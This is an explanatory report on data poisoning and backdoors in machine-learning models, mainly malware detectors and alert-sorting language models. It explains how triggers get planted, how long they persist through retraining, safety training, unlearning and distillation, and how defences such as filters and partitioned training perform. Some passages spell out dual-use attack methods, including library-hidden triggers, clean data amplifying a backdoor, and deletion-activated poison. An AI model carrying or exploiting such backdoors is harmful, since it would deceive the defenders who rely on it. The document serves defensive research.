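The follow-up *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. As in the alert study, the trigger was a user's name. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with that name. Another copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the model answered 72% of questions in German if they included the name. It never did so for other names or without a name.

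A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let the model's tendency to use German be

w_task + g · w_name

where g is 1 if the name is present and 0 if it isn't. Training on poisoned lists alone only tells the model that w_task + w_name should be high, because the task and the name always occur together. According to Clarke and colleagues, the model then tends to associate German with the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, which pushes w_task towards zero. Only w_name is left to explain the poisoned lists, and the name carries over to other questions.

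The researchers found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which matters because most security models are classifiers. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and were wrongly labelled "7", and on correctly labelled images of some other digits. The classifier misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7s when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%.

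Clean data doesn't replace the poison, however. In an experiment with bird names, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 77.3% of responses with 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect in some tests. The strongest results came from clean examples that closely matched the poison except for the trigger and the unwanted behaviour.

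A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone might therefore find nothing, even though the same batch could create a backdoor when mixed with the defender's own clean data. The calculation also clarifies the doubt about the alert sorter, where w_task stands for a tendency to call every malicious alert benign and w_name for a tendency to do so for one user. Correctly labelled malicious alerts about other users should reduce the first tendency but not the second. The training set had at most 150 such alerts, and without recall figures for other users it is impossible to tell whether that was enough.

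### Where the percentage still matters

Other research from 2026 measures damage that doesn't depend on a trigger, and there the share of poison matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how random poison affects a language model's performance on clean text. If ε is the poisoning ratio, they found that perplexity rose by roughly

C · ε^a

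where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple smooth model of training, a should be 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best solution the loss grows with the square of that movement. Doubling the ratio would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative training examples that such a simple model ignores. Either way, adding clean text lowers ε and reduces this kind of damage.

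Slanted forum posts lie somewhere between these cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated public discussions that favoured one named thing over another, as real posts might favour one product over its competitor, and trained models on data containing them. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured option 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 73.9% at 0.1%. The effect grew steadily with the amount of poison, probably because genuine text about the same things also influences which one the model prefers. False posts about a well-known hacking group would face the same competition from genuine text, though posts about a new or obscure group would face much less.

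### What carries over to security classifiers

The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied directly to a malware detector, because it comes from models that learn to continue text. Even among language models, the required number changed with the behaviour and the training settings. A detector built from decision trees has different limits. The one released with EMBER2024 needs at least 100 training files in each leaf, so a trigger that appears in only 50 files can't form a leaf of its own. This minimum is also a fixed number rather than a percentage, but the defender chose it.

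The general lesson about dilution seems to carry over, but it depends on what the clean data contains. A large corpus offers little protection against a trigger that almost never appears in clean data, but more when clean examples contain the same pattern with correct labels. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, 50 mislabelled generated files did great harm by themselves but not alongside 450 correctly labelled files from the same tools.

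A larger training set may protect against poisoned alerts that name a particular user, depending on how often that user appears in the genuine data. Suppose an attacker plants 100 mislabelled alerts about an employee who accounts for 1% of a company's genuine malicious alerts. If the training set includes 1,000 genuine malicious alerts, only ten concern that employee, and the poisoned alerts outnumber them ten to one. If it includes 100,000, there are 1,000 correctly labelled alerts about the employee, and the poisoned alerts are in the minority. A newly created account would have no genuine alerts even in the larger training set, so the set's size would offer little protection.

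## How long does poisoning last, and what else does it affect?

Poison can persist in the training corpus, in a model's weights and in copies of the labels elsewhere, and each needs a different remedy. If the company finds and deletes the 100 mislabelled alerts, its next training set will be clean, but the alert sorter already in use has learned from them, and a partner that received a copy still has the wrong labels.

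Poisoned samples stay in a corpus until someone deletes them or a rule drops old data. Their effect on the model's weights ends if the defender retrains from scratch without them, and may wear off after enough training on clean data. A wrong label that others have copied is harder to remove because everyone who holds a copy has to correct it.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as how well an attack continues to affect a model under new conditions, such as further training on clean data. This definition covers only the model's weights, as do most experiments.

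### Poison that nobody finds

In a hypothetical example, a vendor collects 100,000 program files a month. When it has 600,000, an attacker plants 500 closely similar pieces of malware, labelled benign, among the newest files. The vendor retrains its detector from scratch every month, and can either keep every file or use a sliding window that drops files after six months.

The last two columns of the table show what share of the files in the attacker's group is poison if the vendor keeps every file. That share depends on how often genuine, correctly labelled malware of the same kind appears.

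| Months after planting | Poisoning ratio, all files kept | Poisoning ratio, six-month window | Poison in the group, if 1 genuine file in 1,000 is similar | Poison in the group, if 1 in 100,000 is similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083% | 0.083% | 45% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.045% | 0.083% | 31% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.042% | 0% | 29% | 98% |
| 24 | 0.017% | 0% | 14% | 94% |

If the vendor keeps all its training data, the poisoning ratio falls to a fifth in two years. This helps a lot if malware like the attacker's is common, because new files with correct labels soon outnumber the poison. If such malware is rare, almost none of the 2.4 million new files contradict the wrong labels, and the detector will probably keep classifying the attacker's malware as safe. The near-constant number of documents needed to poison a language model has a similar explanation.

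The sliding window keeps the ratio higher for six months and then removes the poison completely. An attacker can respond by planting another 500 files twice a year. The window also discards genuine examples of old malware, which may come back into use. And it fails if the old detector's errors carry over to the new one, which can happen when the vendor starts each retraining from the previous weights or lets the old detector label new files.

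An attacker's files can also make up a much larger share of the newly labelled data than of the feed. *Trident* (2026) describes active learning as the main response to concept drift in malware detection. Experts label a selection of new samples, often the most unfamiliar ones, and the vendor retrains the detector on them. If experts label 1,000 of 100,000 new apps and 100 of those they label come from an attacker, those 100 apps are 0.1% of the feed but 10% of the new labels. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) warns that such apps could slowly shift a detector's boundary even if experts label them all correctly. It presents this as an open risk and doesn't measure it.

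### Retraining can renew a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studies poisoning during retraining in intrusion detection. A defender who retrains on unfamiliar samples to keep up with drift may also select poisoned ones.

Yudin and colleagues tried to tell poisoned samples from drifted ones in a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector. Both detectors already had a clean-label backdoor of the kind Severi and colleagues developed. The researchers added increasingly strong random noise to each sample and recorded how much the detector's raw malware score changed, as a percentage of the original score. Noise tends to break a trigger, so they expected the score to change most for samples that contain one, less for drifted samples and least for ordinary ones.

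The researchers describe their preliminary results as a strong signal. One weakness is that when a raw score is close to zero, even a small change becomes a huge percentage. The experiments are also about recognizing triggered samples, so a defender can't learn from them how many retrainings a backdoor survives.

### Do backdoors fade by themselves?

Experiments in continual learning come closer to answering that question. A continual learner learns new tasks one after another without retraining from scratch. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which the model can use only the current task's data. Poisoned samples from earlier tasks are then no longer in the training data, so their effect can survive only in the model's weights.

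In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known backdoors in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. All three stopped working after two or three new tasks, because the later training changed the parameters the backdoors relied on.

However, later training doesn't change all parameters equally. Guo and colleagues compared 200 neurons that mattered for the first task with 200 random ones. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average, and the random neurons' weights by 0.36. The researchers then designed two backdoors that use the stable parts of a model, and report high success rates with six continual learning algorithms. An attacker who can only upload files could use neither, because one requires tampering with the training code and the other requires control over a whole task's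 training.

The rapid fading of the ordinary backdoors may not carry over to malware detection either. The image classifier had to learn new classes of object each time, but a retrained detector keeps the same two classes, so new data may disturb its older parameters less.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model that made it switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. To measure how the backdoor faded, they then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at different speeds for the three ways they had mixed in the poison.

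*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) describes this decline mathematically, for models to which many parties contribute training steps. In its simplest form, the attack success rate after k clean updates is

A · d^k

where A is the starting rate and d is the share of it that each clean update leaves. If A is 100% and d is 0.95, the rate falls below half after 14 clean updates and below 1% after 90. An attacker who wants to keep such a backdoor working has to keep contributing, because a long enough run of clean updates erases it.

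Real backdoors may not decline so regularly. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Two curves with constant values of d and the same starting rate would never cross. A defender therefore can't reliably predict from the first few clean updates when a backdoor will disappear, and three curves are too few to show what makes one last longer.

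### Poison that survives chatbot training

A language model normally goes through further training before anyone uses it as an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in the original training text survives this stage. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones. The attacker had no control over this later training.

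| What the poison taught | Trigger | Effect after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| To write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| To repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| To favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Consistent bias towards the planted choice |
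| To comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a lower standard than requiring it to work every time. Three of the four attacks met this standard. The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share.

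The failure of the fourth attack contradicts an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training didn't remove a backdoor. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an already trained model on a large amount of malicious data, which gives an attacker much more influence. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their own models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, since they had gone through only about 5% of a full training run. The poison did leave some trace, because the answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present.

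A security team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean alerts therefore can't count on this to overwrite a backdoor. A false threat report might have an effect similar to the bias without a trigger. If a model has learned to attribute a hacking group to the wrong country, fine-tuning it on alerts that never mention the group probably won't correct the error.

These experiments measured only what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether such poison can also survive the training of software agents and lead to a harmful action. This matters for assistants that are allowed to close alerts.

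### Can a model unlearn poison?

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed methods to remove the influence of particular samples from a finished model. This is machine unlearning. Its aim is

U(A(D), P) ≈ A(D without P)

where A is the training procedure, D the corpus, P the poison and U the unlearning method. The repaired model should behave like one that never saw the poison.

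*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and a third attack based on random noise, even with a relatively large computing budget. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that residual effects remain in the model's internal representations and decision boundary.

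Other results vary more. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier after reversing 2,500 or 5,000 training labels, and assumed that the defender knew exactly which ones. One method maintained the classifier's accuracy when it unlearned 2,500 labels, but not 5,000. The benefit of unlearning also varied with the type of attack.

Unlearning worked much better on boosted decision trees, which are common in malware detection. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), adding backdoor data to a finished model raised the attack success rate to 100%, and removing the same data brought it back to the level of a clean model. One likely reason is that a tree's thresholds and leaf values come from sums over the training files, so a program can subtract a deleted file's contribution and rebuild only the affected parts. But retraining a detector made of 500 small trees also takes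 little compute, so unlearning seems to work best on the models for which defenders need it least.

Both unlearning and retraining require the defender to find the poison first. Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison stays in the corpus, because the new model learns the trigger again. A partial clean-up may achieve little if similar malware is rare. In that case, the invented vendor's corpus contains 500 poisoned files and 12 similar, correctly labelled files six months after the attack. Deleting 400 of the poisoned files reduces the poison's share of this group from 98% to 89%. If similar malware is common, the same deletion reduces it from 29% to 8%.

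Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for defenders who have identified only some of the poisoned samples. On images, unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) searches for poisoned samples by tracing a wrong prediction back to the training samples that caused it. A security team could start from malware that its detector missed.

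Deleting data can even trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who plants samples that together have almost no effect, then requests the deletion of some of them. The deleted samples had been masking the others, which take effect when the model is retrained. A sliding window might remove the masking samples without any request if the attacker planted them first, since they would expire first. Nobody seems to have tested this on security corpora, so it remains conjecture there.

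### Harmless files that many antivirus companies flagged

Wrong labels can also spread beyond the corpus that first contained them. The clearest evidence is a 2010 experiment in which the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless program files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky's own account on Securelist, reports that after ten days other companies' products also flagged all ten of the falsely detected files, with up to 14 companies involved.

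A 2015 Reuters report, reprinted by Lincoln Daily News, gives the same figures. Krebs on Security (2015) attributes the ten files to a German computer magazine, apparently by mistake. According to Kaspersky, the magazine ran an earlier experiment with a single file, and Kaspersky added a false detection for that file at the magazine's request. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

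"Up to 14" overstates how widely the labels spread. ESET, a competitor whose product flagged none of the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies flagged only one or two files, and that at least one company's online scanner called them merely "suspicious". Kaspersky also accepted that over-sensitive detection rules probably caused some of the false alarms. Results for the ten files without fake detections could have shown how many, but Kaspersky's account doesn't give them.

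The false alarms may have spread to other software. WeLiveSecurity cites a report that at least two products later flagged a simple new program built with the same compiler and settings. ESET's researchers asked whether those products had learned to treat traces of the compiler as suspicious, but did not claim that they had. If so, the effect would closely resemble poisoning, because a few wrong labels would have changed verdicts on files that nobody had planted.

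Employees of the two companies then wrote a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false detections can spread from one vendor to another, and that comparing several scanners is useful if people don't treat the result as proof. They were also concerned about product tests, because a product that correctly classifies a file as harmless looks worse if the tester assumes competing products' verdicts are correct.

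The experiment showed that working products copied labels, but it did not show damage to a learned classifier. Kaspersky could also add a detection to its own product, which an outsider cannot do. Label spoofing might give an outsider the same starting point, but neither of the 2026 studies tested whether other companies would copy a spoofed verdict. Antivirus companies may also have changed their practices since 2010.

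Labels can also spread without an attacker. Panda Security's *automated false positives* explains that in March 2010 the company published a harmless file for testing the connection to its cloud service, and set its own servers to flag the file as malicious. Kaspersky's product later flagged it too. Panda Security reported that Kaspersky had removed its detection by 3 June. That corrected only Kaspersky's product, and each of the other companies had to correct its own.

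SecurityWeek reports a more serious claim by Kaspersky, that an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and caused several false-alarm incidents. If the claim is true, this was a deliberate attack on labels in working products. Kaspersky made the claim while denying anonymous former employees' allegations that it had secretly tried to make competitors' products flag good files. This report has no other evidence for Kaspersky's claim.

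Wrong labels copied into datasets also have to be corrected. Most of the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed checked VirusTotal's verdicts only once. If an engine corrects a false detection a week later, the labels in those papers' datasets stay wrong, and so do the labels of anyone who downloads them. A record of each label's source and date would at least show which ones to check again.

### When a model labels its successor's training data

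A vendor that uses a poisoned model to label new files can end up with more wrong labels. A similar problem occurs in malware detection without any attack. *ADAPT* (2025) describes detectors that treat their own confident predictions as labels. As malware changes, these labels become less reliable, and each retraining can reinforce the errors, which researchers call self-poisoning. *LFreeDA* (2025) tries to avoid this by regularly training a new labelling model from scratch on the original data and newly collected files.

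The results of Košťál and Jureček suggest that labelling errors might grow from round to round. In one of their mixtures, 20% of the generated files had the wrong label, and the new classifier missed more than 26.1% of the generated malware. If that classifier labelled the next batch, the share of wrong labels would rise. This is still conjecture, because a real labelling model's mistakes would follow a different pattern from the wrong labels Košťál and Jureček assigned.

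A backdoor could also return through automatic labelling. If a defender deletes all the original poison but has already used the backdoored model to label new files, that model will have labelled any malware with the trigger as benign, and the next model can learn the trigger from those files. The defender would have to relabel everything the old model had labelled since the attack. Nobody seems to have measured this whole cycle in a malware detector.

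Model collapse is another way for errors to build up over generations, usually by accident. When people repeatedly train generative models on the output of earlier ones, rare cases disappear. If a malware family makes up one sample in 10,000 and a generator produces 10,000 samples at the true rates, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to that family. A successor trained only on those samples would then have no example of the family to learn from. Collapse mostly affects rare cases, whereas a poisoner chooses which error to cause. Collapse is also simpler to fix, because keeping genuine data in every training set restores the missing cases without anyone having to find a planted sample.

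### Students that learn from a poisoned teacher

Companies often train a small, fast model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. A security team could distill a large language model into a smaller one that sorts alerts at lower cost. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) treats these as separate routes for a backdoor to reach the student.

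An ordinary backdoor in a teacher model often doesn't pass to a student distilled from it. The student is trained on the teacher's responses to ordinary inputs, which seldom contain the trigger, so its training data includes few or no examples of the behaviour that the trigger causes. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models don't reliably survive distillation, then presented one designed to do so.

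Researchers have measured the same difference in image classifiers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a purpose-built backdoor had a success rate above 96% in students trained on clean data. The backdoor carries over because its hidden rule also affects the teacher's responses to clean images. The result depends on which images the student learns from, and other data may not pass the backdoor on.

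A student model can also learn a backdoor from a clean teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) poisoned only the images that the student learned from. The teacher already misclassified these altered images in the way the attacker wanted, and the student learned the backdoor from its answers. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers and general language models, so whether a backdoor would spread from one security classifier to another remains conjecture.

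### Thresholds, false alarms and analysts

Poisoning can also have effects outside the model, such as a raised decision threshold. Dolejš and colleagues measured this increase in the laboratory, but they did not measure what happens to the threshold later. If a vendor deletes the poison and retrains the model but keeps the raised threshold, the clean detector will still miss malware that scores just below it.

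The evidence is stronger for false alarms about legitimate software. Lan and colleagues measured them in detectors trained on simulated poison, and the Kaspersky experiment demonstrated them in working products. A false alarm about a popular program can affect every customer who has it installed, and the developer may have to persuade several antivirus companies separately to correct the error.

The work that false alarms cause for analysts is easy to estimate, but measurements of it are hard to find. For a company that scans 10,000 harmless new files a day, the rise in false positives that Lan and colleagues found in boosted trees with 20% poison would mean 300 false alarms a day instead of 60. If each took ten minutes to check, analysts would spend 50 hours a day on them instead of ten. The rise was measured in a laboratory, and its effect on a real team is conjecture. False threat reports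 could also waste analysts' time by sending them to look for activity that never happened.

The effect on analysts' trust is even less certain. Hershkovitz lists managing analysts' confidence in degraded AI systems as a gap in current research, and no one seems to have published measurements of how poisoning changes that confidence. Analysts could lose confidence in a tool that is still mostly right, or keep relying on a poisoned one because its usual test scores look normal. They might also start closing alerts about a frequently flagged program without reading them. If the detector learns from those decisions, a real attack dismissed this way would enter the next training set labeled as harmless.

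## Which defences reduce the damage, and by how much?

No defence has stopped every kind of poisoning in tests. Researchers have done the least testing on the cheapest defences, which control where a vendor gets its training files, how many similar files it accepts and how long it waits before trusting a label.

### Recording where each file came from

A provenance record lists each file's source, submitter and arrival date, and who or what labelled it. After an attack, the defender can use it to find other files from the same source, but it doesn't block poisoned files. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends a signed database to which people can only add entries, so that nobody can secretly rewrite an old one. It also recommends signing a dataset on arrival and having anyone who changes it sign the new version.

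These signatures show that a file hasn't changed since it arrived, but they don't show that its label was right, so a poisoned sample from a public feed still gets a valid record. For data from suppliers, NSA suggests requiring a formal certification that the data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier that hasn't noticed the poison can sign one in good faith.

A defender can also use the record to decide how much to trust a source, but the available measurements are discouraging. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes a program that scores the credibility of security posts on Reddit before another system learns from them. On equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, it was right 71.5% of the time, with errors on 26% of one class and 31% of the other. A patient attacker can acquire all of its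 strongest signals, which included a post's age and length, the reputation of the sites it links to, and the points its author had earned from other users.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies an intrusion detector that looks up labelled examples when it judges new traffic. The poison is in those examples, not in the training set. A filter based on trust scores, used alone, gave almost exactly the same results as no defence.

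### Limiting near-duplicates and single submitters

In the earlier invented example, an attacker planted 100 near-copies labelled benign among 20 genuine files labelled malicious. If the defender let only five of these near-copies into the corpus, 80% of the resulting 25 files would have the right label. The defender could also keep all 100 and give each one-twentieth of the normal weight in training, which would have much the same effect without discarding anything.

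Yang and colleagues proposed such limits against their Bi-Iocane attack but didn't test them. The attack was much weaker with five copies per target than with 100, so a limit would probably weaken the attack without stopping it.

A limit on similar files can also discard useful training data, because genuine programs come in many similar versions and the small differences between them can be useful for training. With a limit per submitter, the defender would have to exempt any security company that legitimately sends thousands of files a day. An attacker who broke into an exempt company's systems could then submit files without being subject to the limit.

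These limits miss clean-label backdoors whose trigger is in many unrelated programs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a trigger in a contribution to a popular code library. Developers who use the library would build the trigger into their own programs, which other people would upload. The poisoned files would come from different submitters and have little in common apart from the library code. The researchers did not carry out this attack.

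### Waiting before trusting a label

Delaying labels, as EMBER2024 does by rescanning files, gives antivirus companies time to correct mistakes. A delay can also protect against poison regardless of its label. If a model is trained without any data from the last 90 days, poison that first arrived 60 days ago cannot affect it.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) turns this idea into a formal guarantee. It measures an attack by how long before training it began and how long it lasted, rather than by the number of poisoned samples. A model is robust up to a time τ if no attack within that limit can change its prediction. The paper uses time because an attacker may be able to produce more samples with almost no effort but cannot make them arrive earlier. The defender must record arrival times itself, since an attacker can falsify a date inside a file.

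The drawback of a delay is that the detector is trained on new malware late. At 560,000 new malware samples a day, a 90-day delay would also keep about 50 million files waiting. Delaying only files labelled benign would reduce that number, but would let in false "malicious" labels of the kind that Bi-Iocane produced on VirusTotal.

Waiting doesn't help if the engines never correct their wrong labels, if the poisoned samples are labelled correctly, or if the attacker starts early enough. Nobody seems to have measured how many spoofed labels disappear within 90 days.

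### Checking disputed files

Yang and colleagues recommend running a file in an isolated environment or having an analyst examine it when the antivirus verdicts on it are divided or unstable. Running the file can help reveal a false label, because disguised malware labelled "benign" should still behave like malware, and a harmless app that contains an inactive malicious file should still behave harmlessly.

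This check doesn't depend on the antivirus verdicts, so in principle it is a good response to label spoofing, but the study didn't test it. Manual review is also expensive. If 1% of 560,000 daily files were disputed and each took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy about 117 analysts. Automated runs cost less, but they can miss malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

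The check misses malware that every engine passes, because nothing marks it as disputed. It also misses clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

### What a filter costs

A filter examines every incoming file and holds back suspicious ones. The three-model filter of Dolejš and colleagues stopped 95.6% of heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of clean data. If a vendor applied a filter with those rates to 100,000 incoming files, of which 1,000 were poisoned, it would let through 44 poisoned files and hold back 15,345 clean ones.

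| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 956 | 15,345 | 16,301 |
| Admitted | 44 | 83,655 | 83,699 |

The filter reduces the poisoning ratio from 1% to about 0.05%. But only 5.9% of the files it holds back are poisoned, so an analyst would examine about 16 clean files for each poisoned one. At ten minutes a file, reviewing all the held-back files would take around 2,700 hours.

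In general, the share of flagged files that are poisoned is

s · π / (s · π + c · (1 − π))

where π is the share of incoming files that are poisoned, s is the share of poison the filter stops, and c is the share of clean files it wrongly flags. If only 100 of the 100,000 files were poisoned, about 0.6% of the flags would be correct. With 1,000 poisoned files, c would have to fall from 15.5% to just under 1% before half the flags were correct.

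If the vendor discards the flagged files without reviewing them, it will probably lose some kinds of genuine file more than others. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, an outlier filter flagged genuine records of rare attacks, including worms. The first version of the defence, which combined this filter with two others, failed to restore the detector's F1 at any of five poisoning ratios from 1% to 30%. A malware filter with the same weakness would remove the examples whose loss would harm a detector most.

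The 95.6% figure is also optimistic because it covers only heavily altered files that the attacker had tuned against a stand-in detector rather than the filter.

### Splitting the training data

Robust training limits the effect of poison that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Unlike the filters, this method has a mathematical guarantee.

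A hash function h turns each labelled file t into a number, and the file goes into part i if

h(t) mod k = i

The hash depends only on the file and its label, so adding a file doesn't move any of the others. The new file enters one part, and the other k − 1 parts don't change. If training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model, the models trained on them don't change either, so one inserted file can change at most one vote.

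Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning verdict and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Each changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The verdict is therefore safe from r inserted files if

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

The guarantee is slightly weaker if ties go to the runner-up. Inserting or removing a file counts as one change, while altering an existing file counts as two, a removal and an insertion.

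With five parts, a unanimous verdict is safe from two inserted files, a four-to-one verdict is safe from one, and a three-to-two verdict has no guarantee. The table below shows the best possible guarantee, which requires all the models to agree, for the Bi-Iocane training set and the much larger one in EMBER2024.

| Parts | Inserted files covered, at best | Files per part, of 168,749 | Files per part, of 2,626,000 |
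|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 33,750 | 525,200 |
| 50 | 25 | 3,375 | 52,520 |
| 200 | 100 | 844 | 13,130 |

Guaranteeing a correct result despite the 100 poisoned files per target in the Bi-Iocane experiment would leave each model with about 840 training files. If only 90% of the models agreed, the defender would need to split the training data into 250 parts of 675 files each. The same guarantee is much easier to provide with a larger corpus, because each model gets more files.

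Yang and colleagues tested the method with only five parts. Their attack still succeeded 86.38% of the time with labels from 13 engines, compared with 92.08% without a defence. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covered at most two inserted files. The hash would have spread 100 poisoned files fairly evenly across the parts, so each model would have learned from about 20 of them, in a training set one-fifth the size of the full one.

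### The price in accuracy

Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on two image datasets, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The table's last column gives the number of inserted or removed training images that the method can withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
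| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

Splitting the data works well on the digits, where a model can learn a lot from 20 to 50 examples. On the photographs, splitting it into more parts lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the models made more mistakes and agreed less often.

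In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) repeated the test on about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. When they counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%, which suggests that easier tasks lose less.

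Choosing between malicious and benign is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so a malware detector might lose less accuracy. But a security product must also keep false alarms very low, which neither study tested. Training on small parts would require changes to the detector. With EMBER2024's minimum of 100 files per leaf, a tree trained on 844 files could have at most eight leaves instead of 64.

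A defender can estimate the loss without building the whole system. Wang and Feizi found that where the vote was accurate, it was only somewhat more accurate than the individual models. Training one detector on 844 files and measuring its recall would therefore give a useful, slightly low estimate of the whole system's recall. Computing time may matter less. With 16 parts and smaller networks, total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, although classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

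### Protection beyond the guarantee

Splitting the data can help even when there are more poisoned samples than the guarantee covers, because one poisoned sample is often not enough to change a model. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors using mislabelled images with either a large, obvious trigger or a single-pixel trigger.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Total poisoning ratio | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 parts |
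|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 0.0025% | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large | 384 | 0.03% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 0.3% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting leaves the poisoning ratio in each part about the same but reduces the number of poisoned images in each model's training data. With the one-pixel trigger, 80 poisoned images per part (1,281 divided by 16) had almost no effect, apparently because that trigger needed many examples. The large trigger worked with 24 per part. A defender can't know in advance which kind of trigger an attacker will use.

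Levine and Feizi also describe a semi-supervised version for attacks that change only labels. Every model can learn from all the files without their labels, but is given the labels for only one part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version achieved 89.02% accuracy, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. It suits a defender who fears an insider will relabel files already in the corpus, but it doesn't cover label spoofing, in which the attacker adds new files.

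*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the basic guarantee by using samples in several overlapping training sets, in a pattern that limits how many models each one can affect. Better voting may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the underlying models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, large improvements would have to come from models that need less data.

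### Newer defences for security data

Spelter and colleagues designed a defence for intrusion detectors that may already contain a backdoor. It changes one feature at a time in records of malicious traffic and searches for the smallest change that makes the detector classify them as benign. A backdoor trigger should need only a small change, but clean detectors are also sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st.

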